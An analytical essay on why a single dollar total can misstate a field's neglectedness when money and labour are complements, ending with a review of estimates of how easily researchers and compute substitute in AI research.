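Returns could plausibly diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns do. Suppose the value of one more unit of effective resources is proportional to 1/R^η, where R is the amount of effective resources. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1 and diminish more slowly when η is smaller. More money then raises the return to labour whenever σ is below 1/η. In Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet model of researchers who work on every question at once, doubling investment cut the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4 rather than 2. That corresponds to an η of about 0.5, which would raise the threshold for σ from 1 to about 2, and the commenter's claim would hold comfortably.

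None of this affects the comparison between Field A and Field B in the table. Labour was worth more in A even when σ was 2, a value at which extra money lowers the return to labour. Field A is attractive to a worker mainly because it has so few workers. The $90 million makes it more attractive if σ is below 1 and less attractive if σ is above 1.

### Ceilings and collapses

When σ is below 1, the two inputs in an unbalanced field behave very differently as the imbalance grows. Keep Field A's labour at $10 million, set σ to 0.5 and vary the money:

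| Money ($ million) | Return to labour | Return to money |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.075 | 0.0083 |
| 90 | 0.090 | 0.0011 |
| 900 | 0.099 | 0.000012 |

As money increases, the return to labour rises towards a ceiling of 0.100, because labour's share can't exceed 1 and so its return can't exceed 1/10. Once money is abundant, most of the possible rise has already happened, and a further tenfold increase in money, from $90 million to $900 million, makes an extra worker only 10% more valuable.

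The return to money has no such floor, and over the same tenfold increase it falls about 90-fold. Once money is far in excess, its return is roughly proportional to the amount of money raised to the power −1/σ, so with σ at 0.5 it falls with the square of the amount. A single total would have risen from $100 million to $910 million, implying that workers and donors could now do about a ninth as much good. That estimate is far too low for workers and too high for donors.

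Effective resources also have a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, Field A has 18 units of effective resources. If labour stays fixed, even unlimited money would raise this only to 20, which an extra $1.25 million of labour would also achieve. Whitfill and Wu apply this property to the question of whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. If σ is below 1 and computing power stays fixed, effective research effort has an upper limit no matter how many AI researchers a company runs, whereas in the Cobb-Douglas case it has no limit.

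A σ of 0.5 may sound like an arbitrary choice, but it arises naturally when the costs of two necessary steps add up. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI training method with two parts, whose efficiencies A₁ and A₂ combine into an overall efficiency A:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Each fraction is the amount of compute one part needs. Suppose the two parts need equal amounts and engineers keep improving the second. Doubling its efficiency cuts total compute by a quarter. If it needed no compute at all, the total would fall by half, so overall efficiency can at most double unless somebody also improves the first part. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to produce "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the part it is good at and progress then stalls because of the other part.

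Something similar probably happens in ordinary charitable work. If a project needs a month of fundraising and then a month of research, even instant funding can only shorten it to one month.

### The scarcest input

A simplified summary of all this is that the scarcest input determines what a field can achieve. This rule is much older than the CES function. The agronomist Carl Sprengel published its essentials in 1828 and the chemist Justus von Liebig made it famous in 1840, so *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes* (Gorban, Pokidysheva and colleagues, 2009) suggests calling it the Sprengel–Liebig law. Under this law, a plant's growth depends on whichever nutrient is in shortest supply, so a farmer whose soil lacks phosphorus gains nothing by adding nitrogen.

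Wassily Leontief brought the same idea into economics in the 1940s, to describe how industries use one another's products. *Resource competition and technological diversity* gives Leontief's function as the smallest of several fractions, each of which is the amount of an input divided by the amount that one unit of output requires:

output = the smallest of x₁/n₁, x₂/n₂ and so on

If a car needs four tyres and one steering wheel, a factory with 200 tyres and 60 steering wheels can make 50 cars. It is short of tyres, even though it has more than three times as many tyres as steering wheels.

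So scarcity has to be measured relative to need. Gorban and colleagues say that Liebig's law likewise requires putting different factors on a common scale before comparing them. Parts of the ocean have plenty of nitrate and phosphate but unexpectedly little plant plankton, and experiments suggest that a shortage of iron or silicate can be responsible. Iron is essential to plankton, though they need very little of it.

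The example of Fields A and B gives money and labour equal weights, which assumes that a field needs as much of one as the other. But some work needs expensive equipment and few people. Suppose that both fields need $9 of money for every $1 of labour, which the Cobb-Douglas function represents with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Field A is then balanced, with a return of 0.010 to both inputs. Field B is now short of money, because another $1 million of money has a return of 0.030, against 0.0033 for labour. To tell whether Field A needs people, one must therefore know roughly what the work requires as well as the amounts, and the requirements are harder to look up than a budget.

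Even after accounting for need, the rule about the scarcest input is strictly true only when σ is 0. It is a good approximation when σ is low and the mix is very uneven, as in Field A at σ = 0.5, where labour is worth 81 times as much as money. The approximation is poor when the imbalance is milder. If Field A had $15 million of money alongside its $10 million of labour, labour would be worth only 2.25 times as much as money, and a donor who refused to give because labour was "the bottleneck" would be making a mistake.

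Biologists have found Liebig's law to be approximate too. Tang and Riley (2021), in *Finding Liebig’s law of the minimum*, compared it with two smoother models on data from algae and plants that were short of two nutrients at once. Both were more accurate, and Tang and Riley call the law a "crude approximation" of the underlying chemistry. Gorban and colleagues report that laboratory cultures of bacteria and yeast have a zone between carbon shortage and nitrogen shortage where both limit growth. This zone is narrow when the cells grow fast and widens as growth slows.

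Gorban and colleagues also argue that strict bottlenecks tend to disappear as organisms adapt. An organism that is short of one thing can put more effort into getting it, until several shortages are about equally pressing. So if the law of the minimum holds for an organism placed in a random environment, we should expect organisms that have had time to adapt to violate it. A field might become balanced in the same way if its managers could freely turn surplus money into whatever was missing, though how far they can do so depends on labour markets rather than on σ.

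### Sum, largest or smallest

The CES function also helps in deciding how to combine the separate scores for money, staff and supporters in the 80,000 Hours scoring table. A single score could be based on the sum of the amounts, the largest amount or the smallest. 80,000 Hours takes the lowest score, which corresponds to the largest amount.

All three are members or limits of one family. *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006) studies this family in a different setting, where the inputs are different people's contributions to something they all share. In a "weakest-link" case the smallest contribution decides the outcome, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. In a "best-shot" case only the largest counts, as when several people try for the same discovery and one success is enough. If all contributions have the same weight, the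 outcome depends on their sum when ρ is 1, only on the smallest in the limit as ρ goes to minus infinity, and only on the largest in the limit as ρ goes to infinity.

A ρ above 1 lies outside the range that economists normally allow for production, and makes σ negative. It penalises an even mix of inputs. If only the largest input counted, a field with $90 million of money and $10 million of labour would have more effective resources than one with $50 million of each. Hardly anyone believes this about charitable work, and 80,000 Hours presumably doesn't either. Its rule of choosing the lowest score makes more sense as a rough estimate of the score for the combined inputs, since the two never differ by more than about a point. In effect, the rule treats money, staff and supporters as substitutes.

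Taking the smallest amount instead can change the score by much more. The next table applies the three rules to Fields A and B, using 80,000 Hours' scoring formula. A higher score means a more neglected problem.

| Rule | Field A | Score | Field B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $100 million | 6.0 | $60 million | 6.4 |
| Largest | $90 million | 6.1 | $30 million | 7.0 |
| Smallest | $10 million | 8.0 | $30 million | 7.0 |

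Field B is more neglected under the first two rules, but Field A is more neglected under the third. The rules' results differ more as the inputs become more unbalanced. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff. In its table, the money gets a score of 2 and the staff a score of 6, so a rule based on the smallest input would differ from the published rule by 4 points, or a hundredfold. Four points is also the gap at which 80,000 Hours begins to have reasonable confidence in a ranking.

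The smallest-input rule would be fairly accurate for a job-seeker here. If the 1,000 staff are valued at $100 million, the rule implies a return of 0.010 to another $1 million of labour. With equal weights, the true return is 0.005 in the Cobb-Douglas case and 0.0099 when σ is 0.5. The published rule implies 0.0001, which is 50 to 100 times too low. But the smallest-input rule also implies a return of 0.010 to another $1 million of money, which is 200 times too high in the Cobb-Douglas case and about 10,000 times too high when σ is 0.5. A donor who relied on the score of 6 would be adding to the $10 billion, even though the score reflects a shortage of staff.

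## When does one total still give the right answer?

Field A, the example with $90 million of money and $10 million of labour, is badly run. If its inputs combine as in the Cobb-Douglas function, an extra dollar of labour achieves nine times as much as an extra dollar of anything else, so its managers should move money into salaries until that advantage disappears. The best defence of the single total is to argue that managers mostly do this, so real fields don't look much like Field A. Where managers have balanced their inputs, the total gives exactly the right marginal return, however strongly the inputs complement each other.

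### Spending until the last dollar does equal good

Cunningham and colleagues derive the result for AI research, but it applies to any organisation that buys its inputs. Suppose that managers buy an amount xᵢ of each input i at price pᵢ, and want to reach some level of effective resources, R, as cheaply as possible.

If the last dollar of salaries added more to R than the last dollar of equipment, the managers could move a dollar from equipment to salaries and get a higher R at no extra cost. At the cheapest mix, then, the last dollar adds the same amount whatever it buys. Call that amount λ. A unit of input i costs pᵢ dollars, so

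extra R from one more unit of input i = λpᵢ

Multiplying both sides by xᵢ/R turns the left side into the input's elasticity, sᵢ, which is the percentage by which R rises when the input rises by 1%:

sᵢ = λpᵢxᵢ/R

If doubling every input doubles R, the elasticities add up to 1. Adding up the equation over all inputs then gives 1 = λT/R, where T is total spending, so λ is R/T. Substituting this back in gives

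sᵢ = pᵢxᵢ/T

Each input's elasticity equals its share of spending. With logarithmic returns, the return to another dollar of input i is sᵢ ÷ (pᵢxᵢ), and therefore

return to another dollar of any input = 1/T

This is the ordinary neglectedness figure, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, appears nowhere in it.

Suppose a research group spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on researchers, and has balanced the two. An extra $1 million of compute is a 1.67% increase, which raises R by 0.6 × 1.67%, or 1%. An extra $1 million of researchers is a 2.5% increase, which raises R by 0.4 × 2.5%, also 1%. Both gains equal $1 million divided by the $100 million total. The same reasoning explains why Field B, with $30 million of each input, had a return of 1/60 at every σ above zero.

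The result also holds for large sums if input prices stay the same. When doubling every input doubles effective resources, R, the lowest cost of reaching any R is R times a unit cost that depends only on prices, as Diewert (1980) explains in *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital*. If a field spends T efficiently, its R is therefore T divided by the unit cost. Complementarity affects the unit cost, but doubling T still doubles R.

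Cunningham and colleagues consider it harmless to assume that R doubles when its inputs double. R is only an index, so any extra benefit or penalty from size can be counted separately, in how progress responds to R. In the ITN framework, that effect would be part of tractability.

Cunningham and colleagues use the result to estimate how fast AI companies' research effort is growing. Their R combines human researchers, the compute that runs experiments and the compute that runs AI systems as researchers. Since elasticities equal spending shares, growth in R is the average of the three growth rates, weighted by spending. They take both staff and computing chips to be roughly tripling each year, so the split between researchers and experiments hardly matters. The weight on AI researchers could matter a lot, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to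 internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no data on what companies spend on AI researchers and assumed that this input's share of spending was still low.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that even if a company doesn't balance its inputs perfectly, its spending is still informative because it reflects the company's beliefs about what each input adds. That seems reasonable for a single company with a research director, but less convincing for a charitable field, where the "budget" is the sum of what many donors, universities and governments gave, and no one person chose the mix.

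### Shadow prices

The derivation assumes that managers can buy more of every input at the price used in the total. When they can't, we should instead value each input at its shadow price, which is what one more unit is worth to the work and can differ from the market price. A single total is then correct for any mix of inputs, however unbalanced.

In the Cobb-Douglas version of Field A, a dollar of labour is worth $9 of money, so the $10 million of labour counts as $90 million and the field's total is $180 million instead of $100 million. This total gives the true marginal return for both inputs. Another $1 million of money has a return of 1/180, or 0.0056. Another $1 million of labour counts as $9 million and has a return of 9/180, or 0.050.

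The total can also be stated in labour, by asking how much labour at ordinary salaries the whole field is worth:

| σ | Shadow price of $1 of labour | Field A's total in money | Field A's total in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | $1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $3 | $120 million | $40 million |
| 1 | $9 | $180 million | $20 million |
| 0.5 | $81 | $900 million | $11 million |

So if σ is 0.5, a donor would be right to treat Field A as a $900 million field, and someone looking for a job there would be right to treat it as an $11 million one.

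So a correct total always exists, but calculating it requires the shadow price. We got the shadow price of $9 by dividing the marginal return to labour by the marginal return to money. The total was meant to estimate those returns, so anyone who already knows them doesn't need it.

In *Some Difficulties in the Concept of Economic Input*, Boulding (1961) observes that the only way to reduce many inputs to one dimension is to multiply each by a "valuation coefficient", or price, and then asks which set of prices is appropriate. He thought that no single definition of input was likely to suit every problem. The 80,000 Hours scoring table uses the same exchange rates for every problem, so those rates can be correct everywhere only if workers and supporters are equally scarce, relative to money, in every field.

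### Why would a field stay unbalanced?

A defender of the single total can answer that market prices are good enough, because large gaps between them and shadow prices should not last. In the Cobb-Douglas case, paying for salaries in Field A returns 0.050 per $1 million, three times what any donation achieves in Field B. A donor who can fund salaries should therefore choose Field A, and the earlier advice to give to Field B applies only to donors whose money can't pay for labour.

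The field's own managers could do even better without a donor. Moving $40 million from other spending into salaries would give them $50 million of each input and raise effective resources from 30 to 50, or from 18 to 50 if σ is 0.5. Strong complementarity therefore makes a lasting imbalance less plausible, because the imbalance would waste more.

If Field A stays as it is for years, the most likely explanation is that nobody can hire more of the right people for $100,000 each. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the existing mix would be balanced if another hire actually cost $900,000. The total would then be $180 million, which would be correct for donors. It would also be correct for a job-seeker willing to work for $100,000, as long as they were counted as a $900,000 contribution. Dividing their $100,000 salary by the total would understate their value ninefold.

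Salaries can understate the cost of hiring even when employers behave sensibly. Suppose a charity with 20 staff on $100,000 each must offer $120,000 to attract one more. If it pays everyone the same, the new hire costs $120,000 plus 20 raises of $20,000, or $520,000. The charity should stop hiring once another person is worth less than that, although the salary in its accounts is only $120,000. This could partly explain why leaders in 80,000 Hours' surveys valued a junior hire at several hundred thousand dollars but hired few people.

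A single organisation can often ignore the effect of its hiring on salaries, but a whole field can't. Solow (1967) makes a similar distinction in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*. A firm or small industry can usually treat input prices as fixed and choose how much of each input to use, he writes, but in an economy with full employment the amounts of the inputs are more likely to be fixed. If only 40 people in the world have some skill, one charity can hire an extra specialist by outbidding another charity, but the field will still have 40.

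More people can learn the skill, but that can take years, as Todd noted in his post for 80,000 Hours. A field can therefore be moving towards balance but still be far from it when somebody calculates its neglectedness. The time money takes to relieve a shortage varies between fields and has to be determined empirically.

Some resources also can't move between uses. If a company gives a charity $1 million of computing credits, the charity can't pay a researcher with them. A grant for a laboratory building is restricted in the same way. Government is perhaps the largest example. Todd notes that civil servants often oversee budgets of tens of millions of dollars, so a slightly more capable official might do a lot of good, but an official generally can't spend the programme's budget on recruiting better colleagues.

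Other inputs have no market at all. Campaigners can buy advertisements but not sincere public concern. Todd lists unusual skills, innovation and leadership as things that outsiders struggle to buy, and gives relations between the United States and China as a goal that a philanthropist's money can do little to advance. He also quotes Karnofsky describing GiveWell in 2013 as "a little bit money heavy and knowledge poor", because it couldn't buy everything it needed.

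Imbalances can also persist because moderate ones reduce a field's effective resources only slightly. Suppose a field has $60 million of money and $40 million of labour when the ideal is $50 million of each. In the Cobb-Douglas case, its effective resources are only 2% below their maximum, so managers have little reason to reorganise. Yet another dollar of labour does 1.5 times as much as another dollar of money. At $80 million and $20 million, the field loses 20% of its effective resources, and another dollar of labour does four times as much. We should therefore expect competent managers to prevent extreme imbalances but leave some that would matter to a person choosing between a donation and a job.

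### When economists allow inputs to be added

Diewert identifies two general ways to justify treating a group of goods as one. The first, from Hicks, applies when the prices of all the goods in the group rise and fall in the same proportion. A buyer who gets the most from a budget then treats the group as a single good, and total spending on the group divided by its price level measures how much of that good the buyer has. This condition places almost no restriction on how the inputs work together, so they can be complements.

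The other condition, separability, concerns the work itself. A group of inputs is separable if the trade-offs among them don't depend on anything outside the group. Masazo Sono and Wassily Leontief introduced the idea independently in the 1940s to deal with problems of aggregation, as Frondel and Schmidt recount in *Separability* (2008). Suppose a senior researcher can replace two junior ones. If this is true however much compute the laboratory has, we can count each senior as two juniors and treat research staff as one input. But if extra compute lets juniors run experiments that used to need a senior, that ratio changes with the amount of compute, and a count of research staff that ignores compute will be wrong.

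In symbols, separability means that output can take the form

output = F(f(x₁, x₂), z)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs in the group, f combines them into an index, and z is everything else. This justifies using *one figure* for the group, but the figure need not be a *sum*. For example, the measure that a commenter proposed under *Against neglectedness*, the square root of funding times talent, is a perfectly good f. Diewert warns that the inputs may not be separable in practice, and that people usually don't know f even when they are. The second problem is the circularity again, because the slopes of f are the shadow prices.

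Hicks's condition is the more useful of the two for neglectedness because it justifies a total in dollars. It also doesn't have to hold exactly. Diewert shows that if relative prices vary only randomly around fixed proportions, economists can still estimate a production function from the combined input without bias, apart from its scale.

The condition is harder to meet for long-run totals. Cotton-Barratt's formula for problems of unknown difficulty uses everything people have ever spent on a problem, and relative prices can change greatly over that time. Cunningham and colleagues could not find a suitable price index for AI research, because the price of compute falls rapidly while wages do not. A dollar spent on compute in 2016 bought much less than a dollar spent in 2026, but the two count equally in a cumulative total.

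Economists disagree about how much this should worry them. Solow discusses a study by Mordecai Kurz and Alan Manne, who tried to build a production function for metalworking from engineering estimates for 115 types of machine tool and 129 tasks. He points out that even this function would change shape if the relative prices of the tools changed. He found this only mildly disturbing, since machine-tool prices might move more or less together, and he advised accepting aggregation without worry when it is inevitable.

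In *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, Brown (1980) was much more sceptical, doubting that stable totals for capital, labour and output existed at all. He wanted economists to suspend judgment on studies that relied on them. He recommended publishing data in enough detail for others to test whether the components can be combined, and considered Hicks's condition the most promising test. People who calculate neglectedness could follow the same advice with very little effort by listing money, staff and other inputs next to any total.

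One total is safer for comparing fields with the same mix of inputs. Boulding notes that when all inputs grow in the same proportion, a combined measure gives the same answer as each input separately. For example, a field doing the same kind of work as Field A at ten times the size would have $900 million of money and $100 million of labour. Every marginal return there would be a tenth of its value in Field A. The totals would rank the two fields correctly for both donors and workers, even though both fields are short of labour. This supports Lizka's advice to rely on quick estimates mainly for comparing similar problems.

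### How large an imbalance changes a ranking?

A total can be wrong by a factor of five and still put two problems in the right order. The 80,000 Hours scoring table covers a millionfold range of spending. When problems differ by that much, a moderate shortage of staff might not change their order.

We can check this with the Cobb-Douglas function and equal weights. Let a large field have m dollars of money for every dollar of labour, and a total of T. Its labour is T/(1 + m), so the return to labour is

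0.5 ÷ [T/(1 + m)] = (1 + m)/2T

The total implies a return of 1/T, which is too low by a factor of (1 + m)/2. Now take a smaller field with balanced inputs and a total G times smaller. Its return to labour is G/T. A worker therefore does more good in the large field, contrary to the totals, if

m > 2G − 1

When the totals differ tenfold, the imbalance must therefore exceed 19 to 1 to reverse the ranking. The next table gives the break-even imbalance for other gaps and two other values of σ.

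| Gap between totals | Gap in score | Money per $1 of labour, σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 points | $117 | $19 | $10 |
| 100 times | 4 points | about $10,200 | $199 | $100 |
| 1,000 times | 6 points | about $1 million | $1,999 | $1,000 |

Reducing σ further barely lowers these thresholds. The return to labour can't exceed 1 divided by the amount of labour, so when the smaller field is balanced, closing a tenfold gap takes an imbalance of at least 9 to 1 in the larger field. An opposite imbalance in the smaller field makes a reversal easier. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a tenfold gap disappears for workers if the larger field has ten times as much money as labour and the smaller field has ten times as much labour as money.

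Donors are safer in the Cobb-Douglas case because the return to the more abundant input is always at least half of what the total implies. A donor who uses the total is therefore wrong by less than a factor of two, or about 0.6 points on the scale. This limit no longer holds when inputs are harder to substitute. At a σ of 0.5, the total overstates the return to money by a factor of m, so if the smaller field has ten times as much money as labour, the error cancels a tenfold advantage in neglectedness.

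This defence works well for the largest comparisons. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends at least 3,000 times as much on global health as on factory farming. In the Cobb-Douglas case, if factory farming were balanced, global health would need about $6,000 of other spending for every dollar of labour before the totals misled a worker about which field is more neglected. For workers, the score of a field as lopsided as Field A, at 9 to 1, is off by only 1.4 points. Since 80,000 Hours treats a difference of 3 points or fewer as a close call, an error of that size is usually within the margin a careful user allows.

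A single total works less well for hard decisions. A funder who uses the scores to make a shortlist will end up with problems that have similar scores, and an error of 1.4 points can easily change their order. The scores can also imply that problems differ by a factor of 10,000, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the real differences are that large. If they are smaller, smaller imbalances between inputs are enough to reverse the ranking.

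Very small fields are probably also the least balanced, because one grant can transform them. If a field employs ten people at $100,000 each and receives $20 million for equipment, it has 20 times as much money for equipment as for labour. In the Cobb-Douglas case, that imbalance is enough to outweigh a tenfold gap in totals for anybody thinking of working there.

### Can tractability absorb the error?

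A last defence of using one total relies on the algebra of the ITN framework. Neglectedness is one of three factors, and an error in it does no harm if tractability contains the opposite error. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* writes the three factors as a chain rule from calculus. The rule still holds with several inputs when applied to one input at a time.

80,000 Hours already relies on this kind of correction when it counts only direct effort to measure neglectedness. It expects a different measure of effort to give roughly the same answer, as long as the user applies it consistently to both factors.

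In Field A, a 1% increase in total resources is $1 million. In the Cobb-Douglas case, effective resources rise by 5% if the whole sum pays for labour, by 0.56% if none of it does, and by 1% if the field splits it the way it splits its present budget. These are three tractabilities for one field. Multiplying each by the same neglectedness figure gives the correct return for a worker, for a donor who can't pay for labour, and for someone who adds to the existing mix. The defence of the single total is therefore valid if the person estimating tractability has the right kind of contribution in mind.

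80,000 Hours' instructions don't ensure this. 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the problem would be solved by doubling direct effort, and most readers presumably imagine doubling every input. That gives the 1% figure, which is a fifth of the right figure for a worker in Field A and almost twice the right figure for the donor. *Against neglectedness* reports that 80,000 Hours described this factor as an elasticity. With several inputs there are several elasticities, and the user has to choose one.

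Asking about a doubling also understates the value of a smaller increase when earlier dollars do more good than later ones, even for a user who chooses correctly. A commenter under *Against neglectedness* gives the example of cash transfers to villagers who have already received $2,000 each. Another $2,000 would bring each villager 5 units of benefit, so the framework credits the first $1,000 of that with 2.5 units, when it would actually bring 3.

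The same averaging hides most of a labour shortage. If Field A spent an extra $100 million entirely on labour, its effective resources would grow 3.3-fold, an average return of 0.012 per $1 million. The first $1 million returns 0.050, about four times the average. Most of the benefit comes from the early hires, and by the end of the doubling the field has more labour than money. To correct the total properly, the user must estimate the effect of a small increase in one input, and 80,000 Hours already considers tractability the hardest of the three factors to score.

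## How easily do researchers and compute replace each other in AI research?

Correcting a single total for an uneven mix of inputs requires at least a rough idea of σ, the elasticity of substitution, for the work in question. Economists have often estimated σ for factories but rarely for research. AI research is an exception, because σ between researchers and compute matters to the debate on whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development.

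### Working out σ from prices

Nobody can observe σ directly, but it affects how firms respond to prices. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a firm that can easily replace researchers with compute will shift heavily towards compute, while a firm that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep the same mix and pay more for it.

At the cheapest mix, the marginal returns to two inputs are in the same ratio as their prices. With a CES function, taking logarithms of that condition gives a straight line:

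ln(compute ÷ researchers) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The slope of the line is σ. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher quadruples when σ is 2, doubles when σ is 1, and rises by about 40% when σ is 0.5.

How firms split their budgets also indicates whether σ is above or below 1. Firms spend a growing share of their money on the input that is becoming relatively cheaper when σ is above 1, but on the one that is becoming relatively more expensive when σ is below 1, because they can't easily replace it with the other.

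### Two estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu applied this method to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 were for DeepMind. They gave each company its own constant in the equation (a "firm fixed effect") so that lasting productivity differences between companies would not distort the slope.

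Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, researchers and compute would be good substitutes: if wages doubled relative to compute prices, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee. This could be true if, for instance, researchers with little compute made up for it by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully.

One weakness of the baseline, which Whitfill and Wu point out, is that it assumes the compute a researcher needs doesn't depend on the size of the company's best models. But a new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one. If companies have to test ideas at close to full size, the useful input is the number of such experiments they can run, and each one takes more compute as the models grow.

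Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, which measures this input as research compute divided by the compute used to train models. They also allow for learning from smaller runs, but a constant allowance doesn't affect the estimate. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and compute are needed in fixed proportions.

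A hypothetical example shows how the same data can give such different answers. Suppose a company's wages stay constant while the price of compute halves. The company doubles its research staff and uses 20 times as much compute, both for training its models and for research.

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Halves | Rises tenfold |
| Amount per researcher | Rises tenfold | Halves |
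| Implied σ | 3.3 | 0.3 |

Each full-size experiment now needs 20 times as much compute, and compute is half the price, so each experiment costs ten times as much. The company can still run the same number of experiments because its research compute has also grown 20-fold, but twice as many researchers now share those experiments.

Either way, the company spends five times as much on compute per researcher as it used to. In the first column it is spending more on something that became cheaper, which suggests substitutes, while in the second it is spending more on something that became more expensive, which suggests complements. Whitfill and Wu explain their own results in essentially this way. Compute prices fell sharply relative to wages, but models grew so fast that the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

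### How good are the data?

The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include operations and product staff as well as researchers. For wages, Whitfill and Wu used company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled in the rest from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices are rental rates for the chips each company was probably using, and the mix of chips is partly guesswork.

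Research compute is the most roughly estimated variable. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

The ratio now looks far too low even for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on the final training runs that produce released models. The rest went on experiments and other development work. Press reports had put OpenAI's "training" compute at $3 billion and its "research" compute at $1 billion, with the second figure spread over several years. Epoch AI took this to mean $2 billion of research spending in 2024. It added this to the $3 billion, for a total of $5 billion, because outsiders don't know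 how OpenAI distinguishes the two categories. Final training runs cost only about $500 million, so most of the "training" money must have paid for something else.

Whitfill and Wu took their training figures from estimates for individual models, so they should have compared final runs with everything else. That ratio is about 9 to 1 in favour of everything else, 27 times higher than the one they used. (The gap in actual computation is probably smaller, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.)

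Even an error this large does no harm if it stays constant. Multiplying every compute figure by 27 adds ln 27 to the left side of the equation, which raises the line without changing its slope. The error can also differ between companies, since each has its own constant. It probably does differ. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai (the last two are smaller Chinese companies). Counting all employees instead of researchers is harmless for the same reason, provided that researchers remain a constant fraction of the staff.

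Errors that change over time do affect the slope. Suppose the invented company's research compute had grown by a factor of 6.7 while its training compute grew by a factor of 20. The true σ for raw compute would be 1.7, but an analyst who assumed a constant ratio between the two would still get 3.3. For experiments, the true σ would be 0.8 instead of 0.3. Such changes are plausible. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, although the three companies they studied fit this pattern only loosely. If they are right, a company's ratio would change as it caught up. The research share of staff may also have fallen after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as companies hired people to build and sell products.

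The estimate based on experiments is more vulnerable to this problem. Fixing research compute at a third of training compute also fixes the number of experiments, so the data don't show how many experiments anyone ran. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, which leaves only headcount to explain, apart from each company's constant. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means only that, at a given level of training compute, companies did not employ noticeably fewer people when wages were higher relative to compute prices.

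Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute from training compute, which also weakens an argument against the baseline. They note that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not change the slope, yet the slope fell from 2.58 to about zero. But adding a variable that is already part of the quantity being explained will usually change the slope, even if the original equation was right.

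Whitfill and Wu also tried several variations, with standard errors in brackets:

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
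| Using local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Something else, such as better research methods, could have raised both wages and compute per employee. To guard against this, the estimate in the last row uses only the part of the relative wage that local pay for skilled workers predicts.

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That is fair for the right-hand column, but it overstates the similarity in the left-hand column. There, calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, on the complements side of 1, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out complements.

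The standard errors are probably also too small, since the usual method of calculating them is unreliable with only four companies. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for uncertainty in the underlying data, the standard errors for the main estimates rose to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for experiments, which gives 95% ranges of about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. These ranges don't overlap, so measurement error of the kind they simulated is not enough to reconcile the two versions.

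Both versions also assume that companies could buy as many chips and hire as many researchers as they wanted at the prices in the data. The single total is correct only if the same assumption holds. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the chip market is not competitive, because Nvidia accounts for so much of it.

### An estimate without prices

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, measured what research teams produced instead of relying on prices. They collected results from computer-vision papers published between 2012 and 2021, 96 on classifying images and 40 on detecting objects. For each, they recorded the compute used and how well the model performed compared with others from about the same time. They estimated each team's ability from its members' publication records.

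Teams with a very uneven mix of researchers and compute should do worse than a Cobb-Douglas function predicts if the two are complements (σ below 1), and better if σ is above 1. Besiroglu and colleagues found little sign of either. Their estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1, and were slightly above it for the tasks with the most data.

A different method gives an estimate between Whitfill and Wu's two, which is reassuring, but I would not put much weight on its exact value. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted is an approximation that works best when σ is near 1. They also had to infer ability from measures such as citations, which are an imperfect guide to scientific merit. And if the need for full-size experiments grows as models get larger, we may learn little from papers from 2012 to 2021 about research at the leading companies today.

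### Experiments and surveys that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on researchers and compute inconclusive. Besides questioning the quality of the data, they think it is unclear whether companies need more compute for experiments as they use more for training. The two versions of the estimate differ on this question.

Their ideal test is for AI companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare the teams' progress. Randomisation would remove the need to assume anything about prices. Because the test would be expensive, they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour.

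Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, likewise propose giving researchers random compute budgets. They also propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If the algorithms carry over easily, companies need fewer full-size experiments and compute is less of a bottleneck. But checking this at full size requires enough compute for a full-size training run, which few organisations have.

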